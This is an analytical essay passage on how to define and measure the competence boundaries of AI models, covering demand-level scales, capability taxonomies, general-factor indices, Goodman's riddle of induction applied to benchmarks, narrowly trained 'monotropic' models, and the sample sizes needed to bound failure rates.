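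Harding and Sharadin leave the tokenizer out of the model because researchers sometimes vary it, although developers train each model with a particular one. In one experiment, changing how the text was split significantly improved models' results on a set of abstract puzzles. Harding and Sharadin call their choice largely conventional. Their rule of thumb is that whatever stays fixed across all evaluations may as well count as part of the model. When the surrounding software becomes very complex, they think it is better to treat the whole as a new model.

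A model and a deployed product can have different boundaries. If a company adds a filter to its chatbot that blocks every phishing email, the product can't deliver any, even though the model can still write them. A product with a search engine can also do more than the model alone.

A capability claim requires only that attempts reliably succeed in *some* set-up, whereas each competence boundary applies to one set-up. A developer could therefore find a superb prompt, truthfully report that its model can do something, and sell a product with which few customers ever manage it. Someone who worries that thieves will steal the model and remove its filter needs to know about the capability, while a customer who can change only the prompt needs to know about the product.

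The same issue arises when people compare models. Harding and Sharadin recommend testing each model in the conditions that suit it best, because identical conditions may handicap one more than another. HELM, an evaluation framework, instead uses the same style of prompt for every model, because prompts are part of users' behaviour. Harding and Sharadin's approach compares the models more fairly, but HELM's is a better guide for an office whose staff will type the same request whichever model they get.

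### Measuring demand and ability

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) proposes something like a standard unit of measurement for the demands a question can make. It provides scoring guides for 18 kinds of demand, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern thinking and language, such as logical reasoning, identifying relevant information and understanding other people's minds. Five concern knowledge of broad fields.

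The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have already appeared in books or online, and volume, which is based on how long a competent person would need. These cover familiarity, which is central to the input view, and human time, which is central to METR's horizons.

The same question can be rated very differently on different scales. In a classic psychology test, Sally puts her marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this question might be level 4 for understanding minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

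The language model GPT-4o scored the demand levels of 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Five people also scored a sample and worked towards a consensus, and GPT-4o's levels had an average correlation of 0.86 with theirs. People can therefore understand a demand level, and software can assign it cheaply before the model under test is given the question.

To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues use only questions that demand at least as much on that scale as on any other. Otherwise a model might fail a physics question because of the arithmetic. They then calculate the model's success rate at each level of demand and fit a falling S-shaped curve. The model's ability is the level at which the curve crosses 50%.

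Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability score of 4.3 for knowledge of natural sciences, based on about 3,800 questions. It has an even chance of success at difficulty 4.3, a better chance at 3 and a worse one at 5. Like METR's 50% horizon, the score therefore does not mark the difficulty up to which the model is reliable.

Unlike an ordinary test score, an ability doesn't depend on the mix of questions. Llama answered 62% of those 3,800 questions correctly. If someone made the test harder by including each of the 699 level-5 questions 500 times, Llama's score would fall below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3.

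Ability scores at the top of the scale need more caution. Level 5 includes all questions harder than 5, and few questions are that hard. To bring the curve down, Zhou and colleagues add an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and give it half the total weight. Some models scored above 5, and their scores depend partly on this assumption.

### One question with three demands

Suppose the manager of a swimming pool pastes in a long, rambling email from a supplier and asks how much chlorine to add. The question makes three demands. In this invented example, the chance of meeting a demand of level $d$ with an ability of $a$ is

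$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.5(a - d)}}$$

| Demand | Level needed | Model's ability | Chance of meeting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 3 | 4.3 | 87.5% |
| Quantitative reasoning | 2 | 4.5 | 97.7% |
| Identifying relevant information | 4 | 3.2 | 23.1% |

The model's chemistry and arithmetic are good enough, but it will probably take the wrong figure from the email. A label such as "pool maintenance" could record the failure but not explain it. Knowing the cause, the manager could delete the irrelevant parts of the email, which might lower the third demand to level 1 and raise the chance of meeting it to 96.4%.

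Whether the shortened request is inside the boundary depends on how the demands combine. If the demand the model is least likely to meet decides the outcome, the chance of success is now 87.5%. If the model must meet all three demands and the chances are independent, the chance of success is their product, about 82%. With a success threshold of 85%, the request is inside the boundary under the first rule and outside it under the second. Averaging would be a bad rule because the model will probably fail at the original email, even though its average ability of 4.0 is well above the average demand of 3.0.

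The boundary also depends on the success rate required. With this curve, a model that has a 50% chance of success at level 4.3 has a 95% chance only up to about level 2.3. The second figure is more relevant when a mistake could cause harm, as when adding chemicals to a swimming pool.

### How well demand levels predict success

Zhou and colleagues learned the combining rule from data instead of choosing it by hand. For each of 15 models, they trained a small statistical program on the demand levels of past questions and whether the model had answered them correctly. Each program used 19 numbers per question: the 18 demand levels and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess.

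They then tested how well the program separated successes from failures. Given a random question that a model got right and a random one that it got wrong, the program rated the model as more likely to succeed on the first about 84% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That figure is for new questions from tasks in the program's training data. It was 81% for tasks outside the training data, and 75% for entire benchmarks outside it. These averages give more weight to stronger models. For comparison, Zhou and colleagues trained a language model to predict success directly from the text of each question. It matched the program on familiar tasks, but scored 79% on unfamiliar tasks and dropped sharply on unfamiliar benchmarks.

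This is good evidence that demand levels capture something that carries over from one kind of work to another. The program isn't accurate enough to serve as a boundary on its own, since it still ranks one pair in four in the wrong order on an unfamiliar benchmark. The drop was also largest for reasoning models. Zhou and colleagues attribute this mainly to gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones, which will matter more as models improve.

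*Nature* published the method in 2026. Its developers, the ADeLe Team, report almost unchanged results from that version, with 88% on familiar tasks and 85% on unfamiliar ones for GPT-4o. The strongest of the 15 models was still OpenAI's o1, which is far behind the leading models of late 2026. The team acknowledges that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since it developed the scales, and has asked other researchers to help define new versions.

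The scales also show that a test's name is a poor guide to what it measures. The ADeLe Team compared the abilities that each of 14 benchmarks claimed to measure with the abilities it did measure. SciBench had the greatest overlap, but only 40% of the abilities in either group were in both. Nine benchmarks had no overlap. A high score on a test of "reasoning" may therefore be weak evidence about where a model's reasoning fails.

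### Choosing a list of abilities

The scales of Zhou and colleagues are only one possible list of capabilities. Morris and colleagues compare three sources for such a list: human psychology, practical skills, and records of what people use models for.

Lists of capabilities drawn from psychology usually have only ten to twenty headings, such as reasoning and memory, and are backed by decades of research. But Morris and colleagues warn of an "anthropomorphization trap", in which people look only for human-like strengths and weaknesses and miss the others. It is also unclear whether a good score for "memory" means a model will do well at any real job.

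Practical skills, such as writing and coding, are easier for users to understand, but a full list of them would be long. The O*NET database has 232 work activities, and ESCO, a similar database from the European Commission, has about 14,000 skills. Any shorter selection is somewhat arbitrary. The skills also change as jobs do.

Records of use may suit policymakers because they show which abilities matter in the economy. However, they lag behind events and can't include work that nobody has yet given to a model.

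In the pool manager's case, a psychological list explains the failure as trouble identifying relevant information. A list of practical skills might class it as a chemistry failure, which the manager would understand but which is the wrong diagnosis. A record of use would show how many people ask such questions, and so how much the failure matters. Lists of skills and uses are close to lists of tasks and raise the same problem of how finely to divide them, so the psychological lists are the main reason to treat capabilities as a separate kind of boundary.

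A recent example is the taxonomy for language models in *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026), which has 14 domains and 91 narrower skills in three layers. The bottom layer contains perception, attention and memory. The middle layer includes language, reasoning and understanding other minds, and the top layer includes planning, creativity and moral reasoning. Fang and colleagues assigned each ability to a layer based on when it develops in people and which other abilities it depends on. Judging whether someone acted wrongly, for example, can require working out what they intended.

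The layers may help trace a failure to its source, but language models often don't follow their order. Fang and colleagues call this form of jaggedness "ability inversion". They treat human psychology as a source of hypotheses, not as a description of how models work, and acknowledge that building the taxonomy did not validate the links between layers.

Much of the space of abilities is also poorly explored. Of 15,934 research papers on language models sorted by the abilities studied, 21% directly studied reasoning, while six of the 14 ability domains each appeared in fewer than 2%.

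According to the ADeLe Team, the initial choice of list doesn't matter much, provided that someone then tests how well it predicts results. The team therefore prefers its own approach over the OECD's capability scales, on which experts assign each model a level by judgement. Zhou and colleagues found that six of their 19 numbers predicted success about as well as the full set, so good predictions are not evidence that all 18 abilities exist as separate parts of a model.

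### One ability or many

Some evidence suggests that even six abilities are too many. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) builds on this pattern. It uses a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which places models and benchmarks on one scale. In the current version, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes, each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. The model's expected score is

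$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

This is the same kind of curve as METR's, with capability in place of the model's horizon and difficulty in place of human time, so a model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so a model with an ECI of 150 should score about 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

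If a single number fully described a model's ability, its competence boundary would be one cutoff on a list of tests ordered by difficulty. Researchers use principal component analysis to check how much a single number leaves out. This method finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variation between models.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, the first such sum accounted for about half the variation. A second, of borderline statistical significance, rose with skill at acting as an agent and fell with skill at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness" in the title.

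*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a much stronger general factor in a smaller collection of five benchmarks and 19 models. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with a typical 40% to 60% in tests of human intelligence. On four benchmarks, the share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The last group had only four models with complete results, so the fall is suggestive at most.

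A strong general factor doesn't have to come from a single ability. Krakauer distinguishes a statistical regularity in scores from a single capacity that causes them, and notes that scores will rise together simply because later models are better at everything. Six invented models show how far this can go:

| Year | Model | Translation | Geometry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 22 | 18 |
| 1 | B | 18 | 22 |
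| 2 | C | 52 | 48 |
| 2 | D | 48 | 52 |
| 3 | E | 82 | 78 |
| 3 | F | 78 | 82 |

The translation and geometry scores have a correlation of 0.99, and a single general factor accounts for 99% of the variation. Yet in every year, the model that is better at translation is worse at geometry, so the general factor would not help someone choose between models E and F. The developers may also have improved the two skills through entirely separate work.

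Epoch AI calls the two possibilities the "deep" world, where one underlying ability drives everything, and the "contingent" world, where each improvement takes separate work but developers do all of that work at once. It treats Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a side effect.

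In a deep world, a better score on familiar tests is a reason to expect success on unfamiliar work, but in a contingent world this is true only if the developer has worked on something similar.

The ADeLe Team objects to the statistical method. Factors describe differences between the models in a sample, so they miss any ability that all the models have or all lack. Different samples have therefore produced different results. One study found three factors, another found one, and Epoch AI found two. The team also argues that believing in so few abilities is inconsistent with believing that models are jagged.

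The last argument is too strong. Jaggedness is a mismatch with what people find difficult, whereas the ECI calculates difficulty from models' scores. A visual puzzle that most people can solve might be harder for models than a contest math problem. All models would then master tasks in the same order, but that order would not match what people find difficult.

A single factor can't account for models with different strengths, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 have in mathematics and software engineering. Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, and warns that a highly specialised model may have a low score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) despite being very capable in its field.

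Even a perfect general factor would be of limited use to someone with a new request. A benchmark can be given an ECI difficulty only after several models have taken it, so the pool manager's question has none. But a scoring guide can be used to assign the question demand levels as soon as the manager types it.

### Whether human abilities fit a machine

The demand levels come from human psychology, and a machine may not work as that psychology assumes. Defenders can reply that a demand depends on the question, not on who answers it. Adding large numbers, for example, takes quantitative reasoning whatever method is used. Zhou and colleagues also left out human categories that are of little use for describing AI, such as working memory and processing speed. The best argument for the categories they kept is that their predictions succeeded on unfamiliar tasks.

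Models also fail for reasons that a list of human abilities leaves out. Splitting a text into tokens differently can improve a model's results, but psychology has no scale for how well a text is split because people don't read in tokens. Typos barely change how much reasoning or knowledge an exam question requires, but Suresh and colleagues found that typos make models less accurate.

New scales could cover some of these effects, as the atypicality scale is meant to do for familiarity, but only after someone has discovered the effects. Until then, two versions of a request can have the same demand levels but different results. A demand profile can therefore give a useful success rate for a group of similar questions without identifying which ones the model will get wrong.

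## Whether "domain" is a coherent notion for a broad model

Anyone choosing a model for a law office will want to know whether it is "good at contract law". That treats contract law as a domain, a nameable class of situations about which someone can make one claim of competence. A sceptic can argue that such claims mean little for a general-purpose model:

1. A claim of competence in a domain is useful only if the domain passes the three tests of a useful boundary: people can recognise its members in advance, it supports inference to untested cases, and it is stable.
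2. For a general-purpose model, the categories people recognise mix success and failure unpredictably.
3. Nobody can recognise the categories that do track success without running the model.
4. Both kinds of category shift with the set-up.

So a user learns little from hearing that a model is competent in domain D.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold without exception, but each is a matter of degree. Premise 1 is too strict if it requires a sharp edge. Most useful categories have central and marginal members, as language researchers found with kinds of text. A firm might trust a model with ordinary tenancy agreements but be wary of using it for an oil platform lease, although both are contracts. Still, a graded domain is helpful only if the model does best on the cases that people consider typical. Bhatia's puzzle-solving network failed on nearly finished boards, which most people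 would have considered the safest.

### Goodman's riddle

Premise 2 concerns inferences from tested cases to new ones. In the 1950s the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that such inferences depend on how we classify the cases. If one piece of copper conducts electricity, that is some evidence that all copper does, but if one man in a room is a third son, that is no evidence that the other men are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* points out that the two inferences have the same form, so logic alone can't explain why only one is any good.

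Goodman sharpened the problem with an invented word, "grue". A thing is grue if someone examines it before some future time $t$ and it is green, or if nobody examines it before $t$ and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far has been green, so every one has also been grue. These observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", and so would any further green emeralds examined before $t$. But the first hypothesis predicts that an emerald first examined after $t$ will be green, and the second predicts that it will be blue.

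Whether a color word's definition mentions a time depends on which words we start with, so we can't reject "grue" just because its definition mentions one. Suppose "bleen" means blue if examined before $t$ and green otherwise. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as grue if examined before $t$ and bleen otherwise.

Goodman called a hypothesis projectible if we can extend it to new cases. He answered the riddle by appealing to entrenchment, since people have used "green" in many past predictions and "grue" in none. *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* argues that this answer is inadequate. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (Scorzato, 2025) instead identifies projectible claims with state-of-the-art scientific models.

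*When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) applies the riddle to tests of AI. Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of 1,000 legal questions, each of which comes with the legal text it needs. We could describe this as success on "legal questions" or on "legal questions with the text supplied". The results fit both descriptions equally well, but only the first covers questions for which the model has to find the current law itself. If the model gets only 60% of those right, another 10,000 questions with the text supplied would not reveal this, but 100 questions without the text would, because the model would get about 60 right instead of 95.

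Neither description is as odd as "grue", which makes the problem harder. "Legal reasoning" is a well-entrenched category, but its record comes from predictions about people, such as that a lawyer who can analyse a statute can usually also look one up. Scorzato's answer offers limited help for now, because nobody has a mature scientific theory of when language models succeed.

Vendors have already made bad inferences of this kind. Reynolds recounts that makers of legal research tools advertised their products as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the products retrieved text from legal databases. An evaluation published in 2025 found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries to tools from both LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Current tools may be better, but the vendors had offered no evidence that retrieval would prevent the errors.

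Goodman's riddle shows that we can't tell from a test score alone which category to extend, so someone has to test the conditions that might matter. It does not prove premise 2. Reynolds illustrates the need for such tests with invented results from an Ontario law firm that uses AI to draft research memos. The firm samples 200 requests about whether a termination clause is enforceable and 200 about how much notice a dismissed employee should get. After lawyers review the memos, substantive defects remain in 1 of the 200 on termination clauses and 18 of the 200 on notice.

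The firm will tolerate a defect rate of 3%. With 95% confidence, the rate is below 2.35% for termination clauses and above 5.90% for notice. "Employment law" is therefore a poor category for this system, but "termination-clause requests" is a good one, and any employment lawyer could recognise such requests. If real results looked like this, premise 2 would be wrong about some familiar categories, though people would still have to test to find out which ones.

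### What a licence shows about a person

Human professionals are uneven too, yet we license them by field. In *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021) had 18 board-certified anaesthesiologists each take charge of two simulated emergencies. Trained raters scored their teamwork and technical performance. On both measures, the doctors' scores in the two emergencies correlated at only about 0.2.

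Eight of the doctors handled both hidden internal bleeding and a toxic reaction to a local anaesthetic. On a 9-point scale where 1 to 3 is poor, their average score for teamwork and other behaviour was 5.9 for the bleeding and 3.2 for the toxic reaction. Any practising anaesthesiologist should be able to manage both. The sample is small, but *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training* reports that correlations between cases rarely exceed 0.1 to 0.3 in other studies.

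Examiners can deal with this unevenness by using many cases. If scores on any two cases have a correlation of $r$, the reliability of an average over $k$ cases is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and measures how consistently the average would rank the same candidates on a different set of cases. *The reliability of the College of Intensive Care Medicine* analyses a specialist examination in Australia and New Zealand that uses two cases and has a reliability of 0.42. This implies that $r$ is about 0.27. The formula then gives a reliability of 0.80 for 11 cases, which matches the study's calculation.

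An exam of this kind is evidence of a doctor's average performance across a field, but much weaker evidence of how the doctor will do with the next patient. If a domain label had to predict individual cases, anaesthesiology wouldn't count as a domain either.

Testing a model on many cases is easy because it can answer 10,000 questions overnight. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that a model that gets 95% of a random sample of exam questions right should do about as well on other questions of the same kind. They doubt that success on the exam implies success at everything else that involves the same concepts.

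On their account, this step works for people because people misunderstand concepts in only a few ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few questions are enough to catch the mistake. Let $f^*$ be the correct interpretation of a concept and $\mathcal{F}_h$ the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions $S$ is a keystone if it is a minimal set for which

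$$f \in \mathcal{F}_h \text{ and } f(x) = f^*(x) \text{ for all } x \in S \;\Rightarrow\; f = f^*$$

No person can answer all the questions in $S$ correctly without understanding the concept. This guarantee extends to a model only if the model's possible misunderstandings are also in $\mathcal{F}_h$. If a model misunderstands haikus in a way no person would, it could answer every question in $S$ correctly and still write bad haikus.

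Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. Even when a model had defined a concept correctly, it failed about 40% of the tasks that required producing an example and about 40% of those that required editing one. It also misclassified more than a quarter of the examples it was shown, while random guessing would misclassify half.

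The models, which included GPT-4o, are now old, so these rates are a poor guide to current systems. The comparison with people is also debatable, because it assumes that someone who defines a concept correctly understands it, and many students can recite definitions they can't apply. But the general worry doesn't depend on definitions. *Position* (2025), a paper that urges researchers to stop giving human tests to AI, explains that such tests are calibrated on a human population and may not be valid outside it.

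A test can be consistent and still mislead. Reynolds cites a study that gave language models human questionnaires about attitudes such as sexism and racism. The models' scores were moderately stable when the wording changed, but for both sexism and racism, ranking the models by score gave the opposite order from ranking them by their behaviour in matched tasks.

The evidence that licensing exams predict how well people practice is limited. The systematic review *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries* covered 24 papers, of which only four had evidence about whether an exam's content was appropriate. *Are Physicians' USMLE Scores Associated With Patient Mortality* found a link between doctors' scores on the US licensing exam and deaths among their hospital patients. However, differences between doctors accounted for only 5% of the variation in the likelihood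 of death, so no exam for doctors could explain much of it.

Medical licensing relies on more than exams. Doctors also spend years treating patients under supervision, can refer difficult cases to colleagues, and may lose their licence if they are negligent. A model with an excellent exam score has passed only one part of this system.

Scores on different tests tend to rise together across models, so the sceptic might also be underestimating how much we can learn from tests. But this pattern mainly helps us judge which of two models is better, while an office needs to know whether one model succeeds often enough at the office's own work.

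### Recognising the categories that work

Research on image software gives some support to Premise 3. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a neural network mislabels it. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) connects these errors to Goodman's problem. The features that make networks vulnerable are "incomprehensible to humans", but they can also help a network label ordinary images correctly. Likewise, there might be categories that predict a language model's success but that nobody can name.

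But software may recognise a category that people can't. Zhou and colleagues trained a program on the demands of each question, and it predicted fairly well which questions a model would answer correctly, without running the model. Premise 3 is therefore false as an absolute claim, though the program is not accurate enough to rely on for a single request.

Running the model first and checking its output afterwards may also be acceptable. The requirement to recognise a situation in advance makes sense for cars, because a car that fails is already on the road. A chatbot's bad draft does no harm if someone throws it away, so the user only needs to recognise the failure before relying on the draft. Checking afterwards works well for a program with good tests, but badly for a summary of a 400-page contract, which may take a lawyer almost as long to check as to write, and for an agent that sends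 emails or spends money as it goes.

### Fixing the set-up

The best reply to premise 4 is to make the claim about a complete product. Reynolds's law firm freezes its model version, database index, search settings, prompt, drafting template, citation checker and instructions for the lawyers who review the memos, then tests them all together. When a component changes, the firm needs new evidence only for the claims the change affects.

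Even small disturbances take a lot of testing to rule out. In Reynolds's invented example, the firm adds irrelevant but similar-looking cases to the search results. The number of defective termination-clause memos rises from 1 to 2 out of 200, and the upper bound on the defect rate rises to 3.11%, just over the 3% limit. The firm therefore can't say whether the product is good enough under those conditions.

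A frozen product also misses improvements, and some providers may not let customers freeze a model or may not disclose what has changed. A customer of such a provider can make only a narrower or more conditional claim. Premise 4 is still a good reason to distrust claims about a model in general, because a model's name leaves most of the set-up unspecified.

### Whether better models will have clearer domains

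Models may become less jagged as they improve, which would weaken premise 2, though Morris and colleagues expect jaggedness to last.

However, a domain can be coherent even if a model's performance within it is uneven. If a model succeeded on at least 99% of every kind of contract, "contract law" would be a good domain for an office that needs 95%, even if the model was much better at some contracts than at others. The important figure is the success rate on the worst kind of case. Premise 2 can therefore become false for one user while remaining true for another who needs 99.9%.

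The way developers improve models may also help make familiar domains match real differences in competence. As Andrew Ng writes in *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, a lab that wants its model to do well in a niche of healthcare or finance may gather and clean a lot of data. To teach a model to use a web browser, it may build many simulated environments for practice. If labs organise this work by familiar domains, a model's strengths should partly follow those domains.

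Competence boundaries may follow the ease of checking more closely than subject domains. *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counted 55 cases, across 22 fields, of researchers building AI systems that improve by learning from their own failures. In 53 of them, the system could check its work by running tests, matching a known answer, using a simulation or reproducing a published result. Law had one case, on classifying charges, and eight fields had none.

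Tan and colleagues also compared tests of knowledge with tests of practical work in six fields, and scores were 35 to 83 percentage points lower on the practical tests. For five of the six pairs, the two scores came from different systems, and some of the results are old. People would presumably also find reproducing a research paper harder than answering a multiple-choice question. The comparison is still a reason to suspect that training creates domains such as "medical questions with checkable answers", which are much narrower than medicine.

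The sceptical argument is strong against a bare claim such as "this model is competent in law". It is much weaker against a claim about a particular product if the claim includes a rule for which requests count and a success rate measured on a sample of those requests.

### Four cases under three definitions

Defining domains by task, by input or by capability can still lead to different verdicts on whether the same request is within a model's competence. Suppose a model summarises English tenancy agreements reliably but was trained on very little Faroese text. It also often miscounts objects in crowded photographs, proves theorems of a certain kind in only 5% of attempts, and needs a search engine to find recent facts.

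| Case | By task | By input | By capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a tenancy agreement in Faroese | Inside, if the list says "summarise tenancy agreements" | Outside, because Faroese was rare in training | Depends on how well the model reads Faroese |
| Count the sheep in a photograph of a crowded field | Outside if the list says "count objects", but inside if it says only "describe photographs" | Inside, because similar photographs were common in training | Probably inside on a list of human abilities, but outside on a list that includes visual counting |
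| Prove a new theorem with a proof checker and 100 tries | Inside, if the task allows all 100 tries | Unclear, because the theorem is new but its parts are familiar | Outside for the model alone, inside for the model with the checker |
| Convert an invoice at yesterday's exchange rate with a search engine | Inside, if the task includes the search engine | Outside, because yesterday's rate was not in the training data | Outside for the model alone, inside for the model with the search engine |

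For the tenancy agreement and the sheep, the definitions differ on which other cases are relevantly similar. This is Goodman's problem again, because tests on English agreements fit both "tenancy agreements" and "tenancy agreements in English". Only tests on Faroese agreements can show which category to use.

Most of the disagreement about the theorem and the invoice is over what counts as the system, so the remedy is to specify the set-up. If tries are independent, a model that succeeds on 5% of them will find a proof within 100 tries 99.4% of the time ($1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 0.994$). Reporting either figure without the number of tries would be misleading.

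The proof checker also rejects wrong proofs, so when the model fails, the user gets no proof instead of a wrong one. The search engine, however, may return the exchange rate for the wrong day, and nothing in the converted invoice would show the mistake.

### Building a domain

Developers could build a system that has a domain instead of looking for domains in a general-purpose model. Leitão Filho, Barros Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Monotropic Artificial Intelligence*, propose doing this through narrow training. They take the word "monotropic" from a theory that autistic people concentrate their attention on fewer interests.

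A monotropic model must meet four conditions. Its developers deliberately train it mostly or only on one well-defined domain. They aim for the best performance there and accept poor performance elsewhere. The training data come from validated physical, mathematical or logical models. The model behaves predictably inside the domain and is explicitly incompetent outside it.

Leitão Filho and colleagues' example is Mini-Enedina, a language model with 37.5 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It analyses the rotating shafts that transmit power in machines, using a standard theory of how beams bend. They used a numerical solver to generate 60,000 problems with solutions, written in Portuguese, and trained the model from scratch. On 6,000 held-out problems, its answers always passed automated checks of their structure and numerical grounding, but at the hardest level it ended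 its answer correctly only 85% of the time.

This approach makes it much safer to generalize from tested cases, at least to new problems from the same generator. Failures far outside the domain were also easy to notice, because the model repeated itself and produced incoherent text when the researchers asked about history, literature or general physics. They acknowledge that this is not an explicit refusal, so the model doesn't fully meet their fourth condition.

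However, an engineer is unlikely to ask a shaft-analysis program about literature. The dangerous questions are those just outside the domain, such as one about a flat plate or an unusual material that the beam theory doesn't cover, because a plausible wrong answer could do real damage. Leitão Filho and colleagues admit that it is hard to say where beam analysis ends and general structural mechanics begins.

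It is also unclear how much narrow training adds, because the researchers did not compare Mini-Enedina with a general model trained further on the same problems. No engineer assessed its answers, and engineers may describe problems differently from the generator. Since a conventional solver produced the training solutions, an engineer who can enter the problem correctly could run that solver instead. A model trained only on beams can't apply that training to plates.

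Leitão Filho and colleagues also argue that bounded competence reduces harm. If $P_d$ is the share of requests in domain $d$, $\epsilon_d$ the error rate there and $H_d$ the harm from an error, then the expected harm per request is

$$\sum_d P_d\,\epsilon_d\,H_d$$

Refusing every request outside the chosen domain removes those terms from the sum, but the formula leaves out the cost of refusing. If a refusal costs the user $c_d$, refusing is better than answering only when $c_d < \epsilon_d H_d$. For example, with an error rate of 10% and a harm of $1,000 per error, refusing is better only if the user can get the answer elsewhere for less than $100.

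An easier way to build a domain is to keep the general-purpose model and restrict which requests it accepts. Reynolds's law firm accepts only requests that are written in English, fall under Ontario law, include the relevant dates and facts, and ask one of its two employment questions. A clerk could check most of this with a form. The model keeps its broad knowledge of language, so it can probably handle an oddly worded request better than a narrowly trained model could.

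The restriction creates only an assigned scope, and half of that scope failed the test in Reynolds's example. Some of the conditions also require expertise to apply, such as the firm's exclusion of requests that raise a novel constitutional issue, which a clerk might not spot. Unlike Mini-Enedina, a general-purpose model may give a fluent answer to any request the form fails to screen out, so the firm needs to test whether the product stays on topic.

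Leitão Filho and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by having a general-purpose model send each request to a suitable specialist. The general-purpose model then has to identify the domain of each request before any specialist runs. If it classifies a plate problem as a beam problem, the beam specialist will receive the kind of problem that its training left out.

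## Measuring a boundary

A law firm that accepts only two kinds of request still has to measure how often its product handles them correctly. The competent region depends on a space of situations, a set-up, a criterion of success and a threshold, so a test has to specify all four. It also has to specify how often each situation comes up, because nobody can test every situation and a sample has to be drawn from some distribution.

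A railway company that wants a chatbot to answer passengers' refund emails, for example, first has to define the population, meaning which emails the test is about and in what proportions they arrive. Last month's emails are a fair sample of next month's if passengers keep writing about the same things. Emails that staff make up are probably tidier than real ones, so the chatbot may do better on them.

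Questions from a public test may be an even worse sample, because the model may have seen them in training. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) estimates that 13.8% of the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, have leaked in this way, and 66.7% in the worst-affected subject. Changing the questions' surface wording lowered six models' accuracy by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Memorised wording probably explains part of the drop. But the largest drops, 19.8 points each, were in law and ethics, while leaked questions were most common in science and mathematics. Some of the rewording may therefore have made the questions harder.

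Like the law firm, the company also has to keep the set-up fixed, including the number of tries. Someone also has to score the answers, and the scorer's mistakes limit what the test can show. If the scorer wrongly rejects one right answer in a hundred, a flawless chatbot will seem to fail 1% of the time, and no number of trials will show that its failure rate is below 1%.

### How many successes are enough

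Suppose the company wants a success rate above 99% on one kind of email. If the true failure rate were exactly 1% and trials were independent, the chance of $n$ successes in a row would be $0.99^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 299$. After 299 straight successes, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, because a chatbot that failed 1% of the time or more would produce such a run less than 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is below some small $\varepsilon$, the company needs roughly $3/\varepsilon$ successes in a row.

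| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The test is hard to pass even for a system whose failure rate is within the permitted limit. A chatbot that fails 0.5% of the time, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 299 trials without a failure.

A general-purpose model might face 1,000 kinds of request in five set-ups. At 299 trials per combination, testing them all would take $299 \times 1{,}000 \times 5 = 1{,}495{,}000$ trials, all of which would have to succeed. This may be practical if software can score the answers. If a person needs ten minutes to check each answer, the checking would take about 249,000 hours, or 125 years for one full-time employee.

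Even 1.5 million trials are too few to support a claim about every combination at once. A combination with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so if all 5,000 had that rate, about 250 would pass. To be 95% confident that none passes by luck, a simple statistical correction requires 1,146 straight successes for each combination, or 5.73 million in total. Leaving some combinations untested doesn't solve the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

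Measuring an average takes fewer tests than measuring each kind of request separately. A random sample of 299 requests from all 1,000 kinds can show that the average failure rate in one set-up is below 1%. But if the kinds are equally common and the model always fails at one and never at the others, its average failure rate is only 0.1%. The sample has a 74% chance of missing the bad kind, and even an exact measurement of the average would not reveal which kind it was.

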